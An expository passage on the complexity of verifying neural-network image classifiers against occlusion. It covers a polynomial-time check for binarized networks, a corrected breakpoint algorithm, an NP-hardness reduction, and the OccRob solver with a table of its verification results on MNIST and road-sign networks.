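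A verifier can avoid enumeration by using the network's structure. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of their input. They proved that checking uniform occlusion takes polynomial time for these networks, while the non-uniform problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to confirm, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

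#### Why one colour is easy

Fix the window's position and fill it with a single value c. The input to unit k in the first hidden layer is then

$$z_k = a_k c + b_k$$

where a_k and b_k are constants that depend on the weights, the image and the window. The unit's output can change only at c = −b_k/a_k. With N units in that layer, there are at most N such breakpoints, which divide the possible colours into at most N + 1 intervals. Within an interval, every first-layer output is constant, so the rest of the network gives the same answer. The verifier needs to test only a few colours at each position, whatever the depth of the network.

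The published algorithm tests each breakpoint and one colour below the lowest, so it can miss an interval. For example, if z = 1 − c, the unit outputs +1 for c ≤ 1 and −1 for c > 1. The algorithm tests only c = 1 and c = 0.9, so it misses the output −1. Testing each breakpoint and one colour in every interval corrects this and takes at most 2N + 1 runs per position, so the theorem still holds.

#### What the hardness result assumes

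For non-uniform occlusion, Goyal and Dutta start from a logical formula and build a two-class network with one input pixel for each true-or-false variable. Dark pixels stand for false and bright ones for true, and the window covers the entire image. The network changes its answer exactly when the pixels satisfy the formula, so finding a successful window is as hard as satisfying the formula.

The last assumption matters because the proof needs the number of free pixels to grow with the formula, so it does not show that checking a fixed 5 by 5 window is NP-hard. For any fixed window size, enumerating regions as in the uniform case would take polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of free values. For a first layer of 100 units, one free value gives at most 101 regions, and the three values of a uniform colour give at most 166,751. The 75 free values of a 5 by 5 colour window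 give up to about 10³⁰, which is too many to enumerate in practice.

### Solvers for ordinary networks

Most image classifiers use units called ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Their outputs vary continuously with the colour, so later layers can add new breakpoints, and the argument used for binarized networks doesn't apply.

*OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical constraints has a solution. OccRob adds a few layers in front of the network that turn a window's position, size and colour into the occluded image. It then uses the solver to check whether any allowed combination of these values changes the label. If the solver finds one, it is a working adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is safe for that image and that class of windows.

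To speed up the search, OccRob divides the possible positions into smaller areas and checks the most probable wrong labels first. It was up to 30 times faster than a direct translation of the problem into constraints.

Guo and colleagues proved that verifying robustness to occlusion is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even when the occlusion is uniform. The check for one shade of grey is simple when the window must line up with the pixels, because it then has a finite number of positions. Guo and colleagues let the window lie between pixels, so it can have infinitely many positions, and pixels at its edge take a mixture of the old and new colours.

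The OccRob tests used fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs. The next table shows how many images OccRob proved safe against 5 by 5 windows in which each pixel could change independently, up to a limit. The networks in the table had 600 ReLUs for MNIST and 343 for German road signs.

| Largest change to a pixel (scale 0–1) | MNIST, of 30 images | Road signs, of 21 images |
|---|---|---|
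| 0.05 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 2 |

At the largest limit on pixel change, a proof for an MNIST image took nearly six minutes on average, and 7 per cent of the solver's queries timed out after 60 seconds. An unbounded occlusion attack could change pixels far more, even turning a black pixel white. The networks are also much smaller than a ResNet-50, which has millions of ReLU outputs, so solvers of this kind cannot yet check the large classifiers that PatchCleanser can protect.
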